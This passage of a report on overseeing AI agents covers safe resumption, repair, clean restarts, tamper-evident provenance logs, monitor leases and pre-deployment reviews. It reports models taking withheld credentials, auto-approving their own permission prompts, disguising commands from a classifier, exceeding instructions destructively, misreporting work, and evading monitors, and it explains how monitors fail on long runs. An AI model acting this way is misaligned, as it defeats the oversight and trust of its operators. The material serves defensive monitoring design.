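Resuming an agent creates a different risk, that of repeating something it has already done. Suppose a user approves a $500 transfer. The payment succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees no result and asks again, and the system issues a new permission because the request looks new. The agent then sends another $500, although the user approved only one payment.

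In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs where the result was uncertain. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Single-use permissions did not help, because the system issued a new one for each repeated request.

Their solution is a permanent ledger that records how often each approval may be used and how often it has been. The receiving service must also recognise a repeated request by its identifier and ignore it. With both in place, the researchers killed and restarted the program in 12,000 tests and found no duplicates. With the ledger alone, duplicates still occurred. The office company should therefore ask the bank which payments went through before resuming its agent, instead of relying on the agent's list.

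An agent framework can ignore a changed decision too. In a test in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a person approved an action in LangGraph, the tool ran, and someone then resumed the run again with an edited decision. LangGraph ignored the edit and ran the tool again with the old value. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Google's agent framework could lose an approved action when several approval requests were open in parallel.

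A cautious rule is to continue only from steps that have a final record of success. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested this by interrupting a database job at three points and letting a new worker decide whether to continue. The worker always continued if the interruption came after the final record, and never if it came before the data changed. It also never continued if the data had changed but the final record was missing. In that case, somebody has to check the database and decide, which is slower than continuing automatically but safer.

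### Repairing the effects

Existing research offers less help with repair than with almost any other part of an agent's life cycle. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Even those 27 cover three different kinds of repair: correcting the agent's own memory, undoing a half-finished job, and reversing effects on the outside world, which is the rarest.

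The company can't reverse what has already happened outside its systems, so it usually takes a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an old one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier snapshot and then compensating for whatever has already taken effect. If the office agent paid the wrong account, the company can ask the bank to recall the money. If it sent a supplier false information, the company can send a correction.

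Compensation rarely restores things completely. The bank may fail to recover the money, and a recipient can't unread a personnel file. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers self-modifying agents, recommends identifying irreversible actions before a change goes live and controlling them more strictly. A late monitor can't do this for the agent's first nine days.

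A wrong payment may also have had consequences inside the company. Suppose the false account number got into the agent's notes on day two, and the agent used it for three payments and a report. On day five, the manager corrected some unrelated entries in the notes. Restoring the notes from day one would remove the false number but also erase the manager's corrections.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Taesoo Kim and colleagues, 2010) offers a way around this. It describes Retro, a system that repairs a Linux machine after a break-in. While the machine runs normally, Retro records which programs read and wrote which data. To repair the damage, it undoes the attacker's action and reruns only the later actions whose input changes as a result. For effects outside the machine, it uses compensating actions.

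In the office, this would mean correcting the account number and repeating the three payments and the report. The manager's corrections would stay. If the new report was identical to the old one because it contained no account numbers, nothing that depended on it would need repeating. But a language model may give a different answer the second time, so a person or an ordinary program would often be better for repeating the steps.

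Both methods need records made before anyone noticed the problem. To compensate for a payment, the company has to know that it happened, where the money went, and whether somebody has already asked for it back. Selective re-execution needs a far more detailed record, which covers what every step read and wrote. In Retro's tests, keeping such a record made programs take 35% to 127% longer and used 4 to 150 gigabytes of storage a day. A company without such a record has to trace the false number by hand through transcripts, mail and bank statements.

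Such a search may miss something. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a repair has to cover everything derived from the bad information, including summaries, and that it is complete only for the derived items somebody has found. The company's repair report should therefore list the copies the company found and where it looked.

### What a clean restart has to replace

Planted instructions can survive outside an agent's memory as well as in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which malicious software packages added commands to the start-up settings of coding agents and editors. The commands ran before the user had typed anything. Clearing the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed them.

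A clean restart therefore has to cover everything that could carry information or instructions from the old run into the new one:

| What to replace | Why | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Context window and model session | They may hold planted text, or a cache of deleted text | A new, empty session |
| Saved conversations and summaries | The harness may load them again | Nothing; keep the originals as evidence where the agent cannot reach them |
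| Persistent memory and its search index | A false note looks like a true one | A copy from before the run, or facts re-entered from their original sources |
| Harness, settings, start-up commands, add-ons | They can act before any conversation begins | A fresh installation from a trusted source |
| Scripts and other working files | The agent may have written or changed them | Trusted copies, or files that a person has checked |
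| Scheduled jobs, queued messages and helpers | They can restart old work or pass on old text | Only those that somebody can justify |
| Passwords, keys and access tokens | Helpers, snapshots or an attacker may have copies | New ones with fewer rights |
| Mail forwarding and sharing settings | They keep working without the agent | Settings checked at each service |

A company that runs its own model should also reload the model from a verified copy.

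The hardest part may be finding a trustworthy copy of the memory. A snapshot from day eight is useless if the false number arrived on day two. Lin and colleagues include memory in their snapshots for this reason, but in their tests on an agent that learned from its own experience, false entries in the conversation history still led to unsafe behaviour in about 56% of tasks. If the office company has no copy from before the run, it is safer to start with an empty memory and load the supplier accounts from the accounting system.

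Backups are also suspect if the agent had permission to change them. Matsuoka warns that a restored backup can bring the problem back, and that agents that share memory or settings can reinfect one another. The company should therefore rebuild all the agents that share memory or settings before reconnecting any of them. Old data may also not work with new software, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends keeping the earlier configuration, the versions of all tools and the steps needed to convert the memory, and testing the whole procedure before anyone needs it.

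Finally, somebody has to give the new agent the old one's unfinished work. A person can draw up a new task list from the unpaid invoices in the accounting system, after comparing them with the bank statement. Copying the old agent's list would be quicker, but that list may contain an attacker's requests and will not show which payments the company has since recalled.

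## What should be recorded from the first step?

Many of the office company's difficulties on day nine come from missing records. It can't tell where the account number came from, what else the agent had read, or who had approved what. The company can avoid most of this with its next agent by deciding before the first step what to record.

### Provenance as a graph

*Provenance* is the recorded origin of a piece of content or an action. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, represents provenance as a graph of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a piece of content or another object, such as an email. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a tool call does. An *agent*, in PROV's sense, is any person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility. The links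 between them record, for example, that an activity used an entity, that one entity derives from another, or that one party acted on behalf of another.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended this model to AI agents in *PROV-AGENT*. They treat a model call as an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, and they link each tool call to the model calls that informed it. They designed PROV-AGENT around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent would choose the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier decisions. One bad decision could affect every later layer, and an engineer could use the graph to trace a flaw back to the prompt where it began.

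The graph for the office agent's €1,900 payment might run backwards like this. A tool call made the payment, using a payment request. A model call at step 4,003 generated that request, using the text in the context window. The harness had loaded part of that text, including the supplier's account number, from the agent's notes. On day two, another model call had generated the note containing the account number, and that number was derived from a stranger's email. The agent did all this on behalf of the office manager, who had told it to pay suppliers.

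If any of these links is missing, the company cannot answer a particular question:

| Missing link | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Email to note | Did the number come from a stranger, a colleague or the real supplier? |
| Note to context window | Did the model have the note in its input when it chose the account? |
| Context window to payment request | Did the model choose this account, or did a script change the number later? |
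| Payment request to payment | Did the bank carry out this request, and only once? |
| Agent to manager | Who asked for the payment, and did anyone approve it? |

Some links are harder to record than others. W3C points out that an activity may use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. For example, the model call at step 4,003 used the whole context window, including dozens of messages that had nothing to do with the payment.

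*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recommends marking how each link in a trace was established. The harness can record directly that a model call used a note. The agent may also declare a link, such as by citing a source, but this is the weakest evidence. Whether a payment would have been different without the note is always an inference, which a replay can test. The survey also distinguishes causing an action from justifying it, since a false note can cause a payment without being a good reason for it.

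### Recording every transfer

The graph breaks wherever the harness moves text without recording it. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia propose that the harness record every transfer between four stores: the context window, the session history (the full transcript kept outside the window), persistent memory, and the environment of files, websites and accounts. They count eight kinds of transfer, including handing tasks to helpers.

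Many of the records contain a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a completely different hash, so matching hashes show that two texts are the same without anyone having to store both.

| Transfer | What happens | What to record | Check that needs no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads something | Source, hash, labels for trust and sensitivity | Do the labels stay with the text? |
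| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and notes | Hash of each item | Are these the expected versions? |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, pointer to the full text | Are all account numbers and file names still there? |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note | Source, labels, who wrote it | May text from this source enter memory? |
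| Consolidation | The harness merges notes | Original notes, any that somebody has revoked | Does each merged note lead back to valid originals? |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, approval and number of times used | Do the permissions and the approval cover this call? |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server cache | Do they belong together? |
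| Delegation | The agent gives a helper a task | Task, sources, permissions | Does the helper have only permissions that the agent has? |

Ordinary code can do all the checks in the last column, but it can't tell whether a summary that rewords an instruction has kept the instruction's meaning. That takes a model, and text planted by an attacker might mislead the model too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting a list of the user's constraints from trusted messages before any untrusted text arrives. After each compaction, a model checks the summary against this list, and ordinary code blocks or repairs the summary if a constraint is missing.

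The labels can also become useless when the harness summarises messages. If it summarises fifty messages together and gives the summary the lowest trust level among them, one stranger's email makes the whole summary untrusted. The harness can avoid this by summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately.

All eight transfers share one record format, with six groups of fields:

1. the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the previous record's hash
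2. who or what acted, who is responsible, and which approval applied
3. the identifiers, hashes and labels of the content that went in
4. the same for the content that came out, with pointers to the full text
5. the checks and their results, plus any constraints and unfinished duties
6. for actions and rollbacks, the snapshots of files, transcript and memory, and the matching server cache

### A test on 240 runs

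Shah and Kathrotia built this recorder and tested it on 240 runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others had one of six types of fault, such as a constraint lost in compaction, a note that had gained authority, or an approval reused after a rollback. They compared its records with a log of tool calls and with records in the style of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software.

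| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The faults that only a model could catch were constraints that a summary had paraphrased away without dropping any name or number.

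Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. Without the links between incoming and outgoing content, the share of responsible steps identified fell to 48.3%. It was 65.0% without the approvals and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after rewriting. A company that can't record everything should probably start with the links between pieces of content.

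The 98.3% figure is probably far too high for real failures. Shah and Kathrotia injected the faults themselves, and the six types match the transfers their recorder covers. An agent that misjudges a genuine invoice could leave a complete record in which every check passes. They also leave tests on live agents in real companies to future work. Still, the results show that ordinary logs lack the information needed to find these particular faults.

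### Recorded but not reconstructable

A log can mention every action and still be nearly useless if it leaves out the details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper therefore measures *coverage*, the share of relevant actions that are recorded, separately from *fidelity*, the share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action.

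Suppose the office agent made 40 payments and the log lists all of them, so coverage is 100%. An investigator needs the amount, the recipient, the approval and the source of the account number. If the log has only the amount and the recipient, fidelity is 50%, and the investigator still can't tell whether any payment was legitimate.

One missing field can make a class of rules impossible to check. If the company requires approval for payments but its log format has no field for approvals, no number of extra log entries will show whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues give a short proof of this. This result explains why, when Kekatos and colleagues tested monitors on recorded runs without approvals, the monitors could do little more than flag every risky action.

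The log should also include the steps around an action. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent was correcting a mistake or getting around the check. To keep gaps in the log from being ambiguous, the harness can record the start and end of each check, and write "no approval requested" when none was requested.

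Later analysis can't restore a field that nobody captured, but a hidden statistical signal in a model's choice of words can partly substitute for a record of which agent wrote which passage. Someone with the key can use the signal to identify the agent. Nian and colleagues report that this method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in tests with four to six agents. It can't show whether anyone approved an action.

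### Keeping the agent from rewriting the log

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple text log that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. The paper recommends that only the harness be able to write to the log, and that the storage accept new entries without allowing changes to old ones. In practice, this means keeping the log under a separate account or, better, on a separate machine, because an agent whose shell commands run under the same account as the harness can edit whatever the harness can.

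In a *hash chain*, each record includes the hash of the one before it, so later changes can be detected. If someone alters record 1,200, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 1,201. Correcting that copy changes the hash of record 1,201, so the attacker would also have to update record 1,202 and every record after it. Anyone who can rewrite the entire log can still forge a consistent chain, so someone outside the system has to keep a recent hash for comparison.

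The recorder described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores eight things about every action: the agent's proposed call, the policy check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources in the context, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning because that varies between providers and may contain private information, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

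They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. None of the tampering was detectable in a plain log. The hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last record because no later record held its hash. Sealing the records in batches of 100 made those changes detectable too. The recorder hashes the records in each batch in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash represents the whole batch. This structure, a *Merkle tree*, also keeps proofs short. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events.

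Neither layer detects a *fork*, in which an attacker prepares two complete, internally consistent logs and shows each to a different party. Bindschaedler and colleagues caught all ten forks by publishing the batch hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company that only wants to check its own agent. The office company could also send its latest hash to its accountant every hour. An attacker could then secretly rewrite only the records made since the last message.

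Well-organised records are also easier to search. In an attack simulated by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for policy checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so the difference would probably be smaller in a real incident.

### What no log shows

A hash chain protects existing records, but it stays intact when an action was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and false entries in a log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the harness flagged them all. The office company should therefore compare the agent's payment records with the bank statement, even if every hash matches.

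Some channels bypass the recorder, such as a script that sends data by itself or a message left for another agent in a shared file. An attacker might also flood the harness with events until it skips some, a problem Shah and Kathrotia leave open. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the tool gateway in a sealed part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass secretly, but they have not built such a gateway and expect some risk to remain.

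A log cannot correct information that was false when it arrived. If a thief sends an email in the supplier's name, the harness will record the email, its hash and the apparent sender. Every later link may be accurate, but the account number will still be the thief's. Only a check outside the run, such as a phone call to the supplier, would reveal this. An attacker who fully controls the agent's machine can also write false entries with valid hashes. The chain then protects only what the harness wrote before the attack.

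### What recording costs

Keeping these records takes little computing time or storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, seven of the eight transfers took a median of 12 to 22 millionths of a second to record, and the eighth, compaction, took 82. The average record was 524 bytes. The Agent Flight Recorder needed similar resources, about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. If each of the office agent's first 4,000 steps involved two transfers, recording all nine days would take about 4 megabytes and less than a second of computing time.

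These figures mainly cover identifiers, hashes and labels. The full text of emails and web pages needs extra storage, and each check by a model requires another model call. A thousand transfers produce about half a megabyte of ordinary records, but archiving the screenshots could take hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes. The harness can't capture them again later because the screen will have changed. It can save space by storing only the relevant part of each image, or only what changed since the last one.

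Privacy is the stronger objection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes the log itself a valuable target. The office agent's log could hold a copy of every personnel file the agent opened. Data-protection law generally expects organisations to keep only the personal data they need. Nian and colleagues accept that their proposal does not resolve the conflict between this expectation and complete logging.

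The company can partly protect sensitive text by keeping it in encrypted storage and putting only a hash in the log. For short items such as account numbers, it should use a *keyed* hash, which requires a secret key to calculate, because otherwise someone could hash every possible number until one matched.

The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys. But a court or an attacker who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the individual keys from it. For the same reason, the company can't erase an event just by deleting its individual key.

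Deletion can also conflict with provenance. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep the source of a note for as long as the note exists. If the company deletes emails after a year but the agent still uses a note with a number from one of them, the note's link to its source will be broken. The company could delete the note as well, or have someone confirm the number from another source and record that source.

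### The minimum for a later monitor

A monitor that takes over may have to apply rules that nobody had thought of when the run began. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to prepare for this by having one model read each finished run once and write a factual account of it without seeing any rules. A second model later checked new rules against this account alone. Over 900 runs, checking this way was at least as accurate for all eight sets of rules as having the same model reread the whole run, and significantly more accurate for four. On one benchmark, checking eight rules used about a fifth as much text as rereading.

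The largest gains were on rules that described a forbidden action without naming the tool. Gains were also large on one rule that combines several facts. For a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, a model reading the account scored 0.840, while the same model reading the full run scored 0.591 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the accounts lost details from long tool outputs and message contents, and sometimes did not record who had acted. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a plain list of actions, extracted by fixed rules, worked better for some simple bans. A written account is therefore a useful guide for the next monitor, but the company should keep the original records too.

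The minimum handover record can leave out screenshots and the model's reasoning, which are expensive or sensitive and often not decisive. It should contain at least these items:

| Item | Why a later monitor needs it |
|---|---|
| The owner's instructions, with author and time, including any later changes | To know the agent's task and limits |
| Every action, with its arguments, result and time | To calculate totals and recognise repeated payments |
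| Every approval and refusal, what it covers, and how often the agent has used it | To avoid blocking permitted actions or allowing the same one twice |
| The source and labels of everything the agent has read, with a hash and a pointer to the text | To know whether the agent has read private data or untrusted content |
| The sources of every note and summary | To trace a fact back to its origin |
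| The present context window, notes and working files | To know what will influence the next step |
| All helpers, scheduled jobs, queued messages and active credentials | To find work that could continue elsewhere |
| The times at which recording started, stopped or failed, and a recent hash held by an outsider | To know where the record has gaps and whether anyone has changed it |

With this record, the monitor that joins the office agent at step 4,000 can add up the month's payments and set the rule on outside messages to its correct state before the next tool call. When the agent tries to pay the €1,900 at step 4,003, the monitor can trace the account number from the payment request back through the note to the stranger's email, and hold the payment until someone calls the supplier.

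## How can a deployment rule out an unwatched start?

Good records let a late monitor catch up, but it is better to have the monitor in place from the start. When the office company sets up its next agent, it can require monitoring to be active before the agent starts and for as long as it runs.

### Credentials that work only through the monitor

The company can keep the bank login, the mail password and the key to the model provider in the tool gateway, where the monitor checks every call, instead of giving them to the agent. An employee can still start an agent by another route, but that agent can't pay suppliers or send company mail. If it depends on the company's key to reach a model, it can't run at all. Anthropic was building this kind of control in August 2026 to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections on its internal model service.

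The main drawback is delay, because somebody has to connect each new tool to the gateway. Employees who get tired of waiting will probably give the agent their own login.

The agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model sometimes searched for a Slack or GitHub login when they lacked one. In several cases they inspected the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In its monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. Even so, the keys should be on a different machine from the agent. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models to keep the keys outside the test environment.

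Helpers need to meet the same launch conditions as the main agent. In another case from the *System Card*, an early version tried to start a helper with its permission checks switched off, and a safeguard blocked it. It then started the helper with the normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever the helper asked for permission. If a launch requires a person's approval, that approval therefore has to come through a channel the agent can't type into, such as the manager's phone. On Kubernetes, an admission check can also refuse any new container that has no monitor.

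### Leases that run out when the monitor fails

A *lease* is a permission that expires unless something renews it. The gateway could give the agent a five-minute lease and renew it only while the monitor responds. When the lease runs out, the gateway automatically refuses further calls and a small program outside the harness freezes the agent, even if nobody has noticed the failure.

Leases are unnecessary for calls that the monitor must approve in advance, because those calls can't go through while the monitor is down. They are useful in other cases, such as when shell commands bypass the gateway or the monitor reads the log a few seconds behind the agent. They limit the time the agent can run unwatched to the length of one lease, but anything it has already set in motion, such as a scheduled bank payment, can still happen after the lease ends.

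The company has to choose the length. Suppose the monitor fails 50 times a year: 40 times for 2 minutes, nine times for 20 minutes and once for 5 hours. If the gateway renews leases continuously until each failure, these invented figures give:

| Length of lease | Times the agent stops | Minutes stopped | Minutes unwatched | Longest unwatched stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 | 510 | 50 | 1 minute |
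| 5 minutes | 10 | 430 | 130 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 270 | 290 | 30 minutes |
| No lease | 0 | 0 | 560 | 5 hours |

Lengthening the lease from one minute to five avoids 40 of the 50 stops and adds only 80 unwatched minutes a year. But an agent can make many payments in five minutes, so the company might use a short lease for payments and a longer one for reading mail.

Some companies already use short leases for other reasons. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), privileged accounts on its cloud systems require a new login every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. These renewals don't depend on whether a monitor is working.

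A monitor can also respond without catching violations. It may have loaded an empty rule list, or somebody may have exempted the agent's traffic, as happened with Anthropic's contractors. A better test is for the gateway to submit a fake violation every few minutes, such as a payment to a made-up account, and renew the lease only if the monitor flags it. This shows that one rule works, but the others may still be broken.

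### No log, no start

The launcher can also test the log before the agent starts. It writes a test record, tries to read it back from the separate machine that stores the log, and starts the agent only if the record comes back. The check takes a second or so, but it doesn't show that the log will still work an hour later, when the disk may be full. The lease should therefore depend on the log as well as the monitor.

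Administrators have long had this option on ordinary computers, where they can set the Linux audit service to halt the machine when it runs out of disk space. Few would want that on a web server, because anyone who can flood the log could then shut the server down. An attacker could stop the office agent in the same way, but most companies would be better off with the agent stopped than with it running unrecorded.

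### The outage that stops every agent at once

If a large company's 100 agents depend on one monitor, they all stop within minutes of its failure. Customers get no replies, invoices go unpaid, and jobs stop halfway. In a hospital or a power station, stopping the agents could easily be worse than letting them run unwatched for a few minutes.

A second monitor on separate equipment helps, unless both use the same model provider or receive the same faulty update. The company can also let agents keep their read permissions during an outage and remove only their permission to change things. They might still read an attacker's text, so the log has to be working. When the monitor comes back, the gateway should readmit the agents a few at a time, because if all 100 request a lease at once, they may bring the monitor down again.

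Agents may also try to work around the outage. The *System Card* reports that when a classifier that had to approve commands was down, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes encoded their commands to disguise them. These attempts failed, but they are a good reason to freeze agents from outside during an outage instead of letting them keep retrying after error messages.

During an outage, somebody will also want an emergency exemption, and exemptions tend to stay in place after the emergency ends. According to thezvi, the contractor traffic at Anthropic skipped the biological-weapons filter for almost a year because it carried an "internal use" flag. Each exemption should have an end date that the gateway enforces.

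Even a working monitor will sometimes stop an agent by mistake. OpenAI warned customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

### Restarts on a schedule

A scheduled clean restart limits how much history a run can accumulate. If the office agent restarts every night, a monitor that joins late has at most one day to reconstruct instead of nine. The gateway can enforce the schedule by refusing to renew any lease after 24 hours, which also prevents busy employees from postponing the restart.

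How often to restart depends on what a restart costs. Suppose a prepared restart costs €30 in lost time, somebody compromises the agent once in 10,000 hours on average, and a compromised agent costs the company €2,500 an hour, as in the earlier example. If the agent restarts every T hours and each restart removes the compromise, a compromise lasts T/2 hours on average. The expected cost per hour is then

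30/T + (2,500/10,000) × T/2

which is lowest at T = √(2 × 30/0.25), or about 15 hours. If a restart costs €3,000, as it did for the unprepared company, the best interval is about six and a half days. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making restarts cheap, for example by keeping the task list in the accounting system and not in the agent's notes.

The calculation assumes a clean restart. If the agent reloads its own notes each morning, the unseen part of its history is much longer than a day.

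### Finding the agents that never met the conditions

Launch conditions apply only to agents that somebody starts through the approved route. To find the others, the company needs a register of approved agents, with an owner, a purpose, a monitor and an end date for each. It can then compare the register with what is actually on its systems:

| Compare the register with | What turns up | What it misses |
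|---|---|---|
| Accounts, keys and app permissions | Agents with their own credentials; keys of agents that should have ended | Agents that use an employee's login or a stolen key |
| Network traffic to model providers | Machines that call a model, and how often | Models on the same machine, agents on home networks or inside approved online services; chatbots can look like agents |
| Running processes | Known harnesses, local models, scripts that launch tools | Agents that are inactive during the scan, renamed scripts, rented servers |
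| Bills and expense claims | Paid subscriptions and rented servers | Free accounts and anything an employee pays for privately |

Unauthorized use of a valid key is particularly hard to spot. rud.is describes an incident in April 2026 in which contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key could be used to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but checking a list of valid keys would not have revealed the problem.

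Repeated scans help find agents that run only occasionally. If each scan has an independent one-in-three chance of finding such an agent, roughly the rate of Canale and Soulis's detector, six scans will find it about 91% of the time. But scans at the same hour each night are not independent, so the company should vary the times.

The company can also estimate how many agents it has missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the network search finds 30 agents, the credential search finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The network search found 12 of the 20 agents on the credential list, or 60%. If the searches are independent, it probably found about 60% of all agents, so there are about 50 in total. The company knows of 38, which leaves about 12 to find. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss an agent that uses a local model and its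 owner's login.

Any agent the searches find has already been running, so the company should investigate it as a late monitor would before adding it to the register.

### A 24-hour check before internal use

Anthropic used to let its own employees use a new model as soon as it judged from tests during training that a version was ready. For Mythos Preview, it was worried enough about the model's abilities to add a 24-hour review before employees could use it.

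During the review, only a small test group could use the model, and nobody could run it in agent tools such as Claude Code. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel:

- An automated investigator tested the model's behaviour in simulated situations. The team also tested a version of the model with its awareness of being in a test artificially suppressed.
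- Other tests measured whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how well it could reason without writing anything down.
- The team gave the model a week of real requests from Anthropic's internal coding agents and monitored what it did with them.
- Reviewers looked at its recent behaviour in training.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys.

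The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before they allowed agents to use the model. The first version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026.

The review found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction it had received. But it was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor flagging it. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

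The most worrying behaviour came later, in ordinary internal use. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite warnings to be careful.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this. The automated investigator is poor at simulating the very long sessions in which such behaviour occurs. Many of the worst actions are so rare that only a large number of sessions would reveal them. The small test group also tried the model in fewer situations, and the 24-hour limit led the team to focus on blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside real agent harnesses.

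A check before launch does not replace monitoring afterwards. If a harmful action occurs in one out of every 10,000 sessions, a test of 500 sessions has only about a 5% chance of including it.

OpenAI now has a similar gate. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

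Anthropic requires outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to something close to a launch checklist. Before each cybersecurity evaluation, the tester should confirm that the test environment is sealed and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. The tester should also check that the task is possible, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. During the run, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the agent goes outside its permitted scope.

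### How much developers' monitors catch

Anthropic mostly monitors its internal agents after the fact. It estimates that at least one monitor covers most of the input to its common coding agents, because a typical run has many steps, even though the sampling rates for individual steps look low in places. A second stage discards about 95% of the alerts from the monitor that reads both input and output, and researchers review roughly 50 runs a week by hand.

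The *Alignment Risk Update* reports that a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring. The current monitor held up against most of the moderately sophisticated strategies but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. The company also admits that the monitoring can be switched off in simple ways, and that the monitoring's effectiveness depends partly on models not knowing about such weaknesses.

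The current monitor can miss more attacks when a run is long. On a hard set of 20 attacks, it caught 87%. When the researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each attack, it caught 63%, and when they added another 200,000 tokens after the attack, it caught 32%. Anthropic points out that its monitor normally checks a run many times as it grows, so the 32% figure is less relevant to its own system. It is more relevant to a late monitor that reads a nine-day log all at once. On a different set of dangerous runs, the monitor still caught 87% after 400,000 tokens of harmless text, so the effect depends heavily on the attack. A company with a long backlog should still have the monitor read it in short, overlapping pieces.

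OpenAI reports that it monitors complete internal runs of Astra and similar models, including their written reasoning. It has added similar monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. But monitors can still miss problems in the runs they cover. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In the company's other tests, however, Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

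### Can outsiders judge these figures?

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that they can't. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, made-up records of harmful runs. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these records, but a later filter may discard the flagged ones before a person sees them. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every run that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

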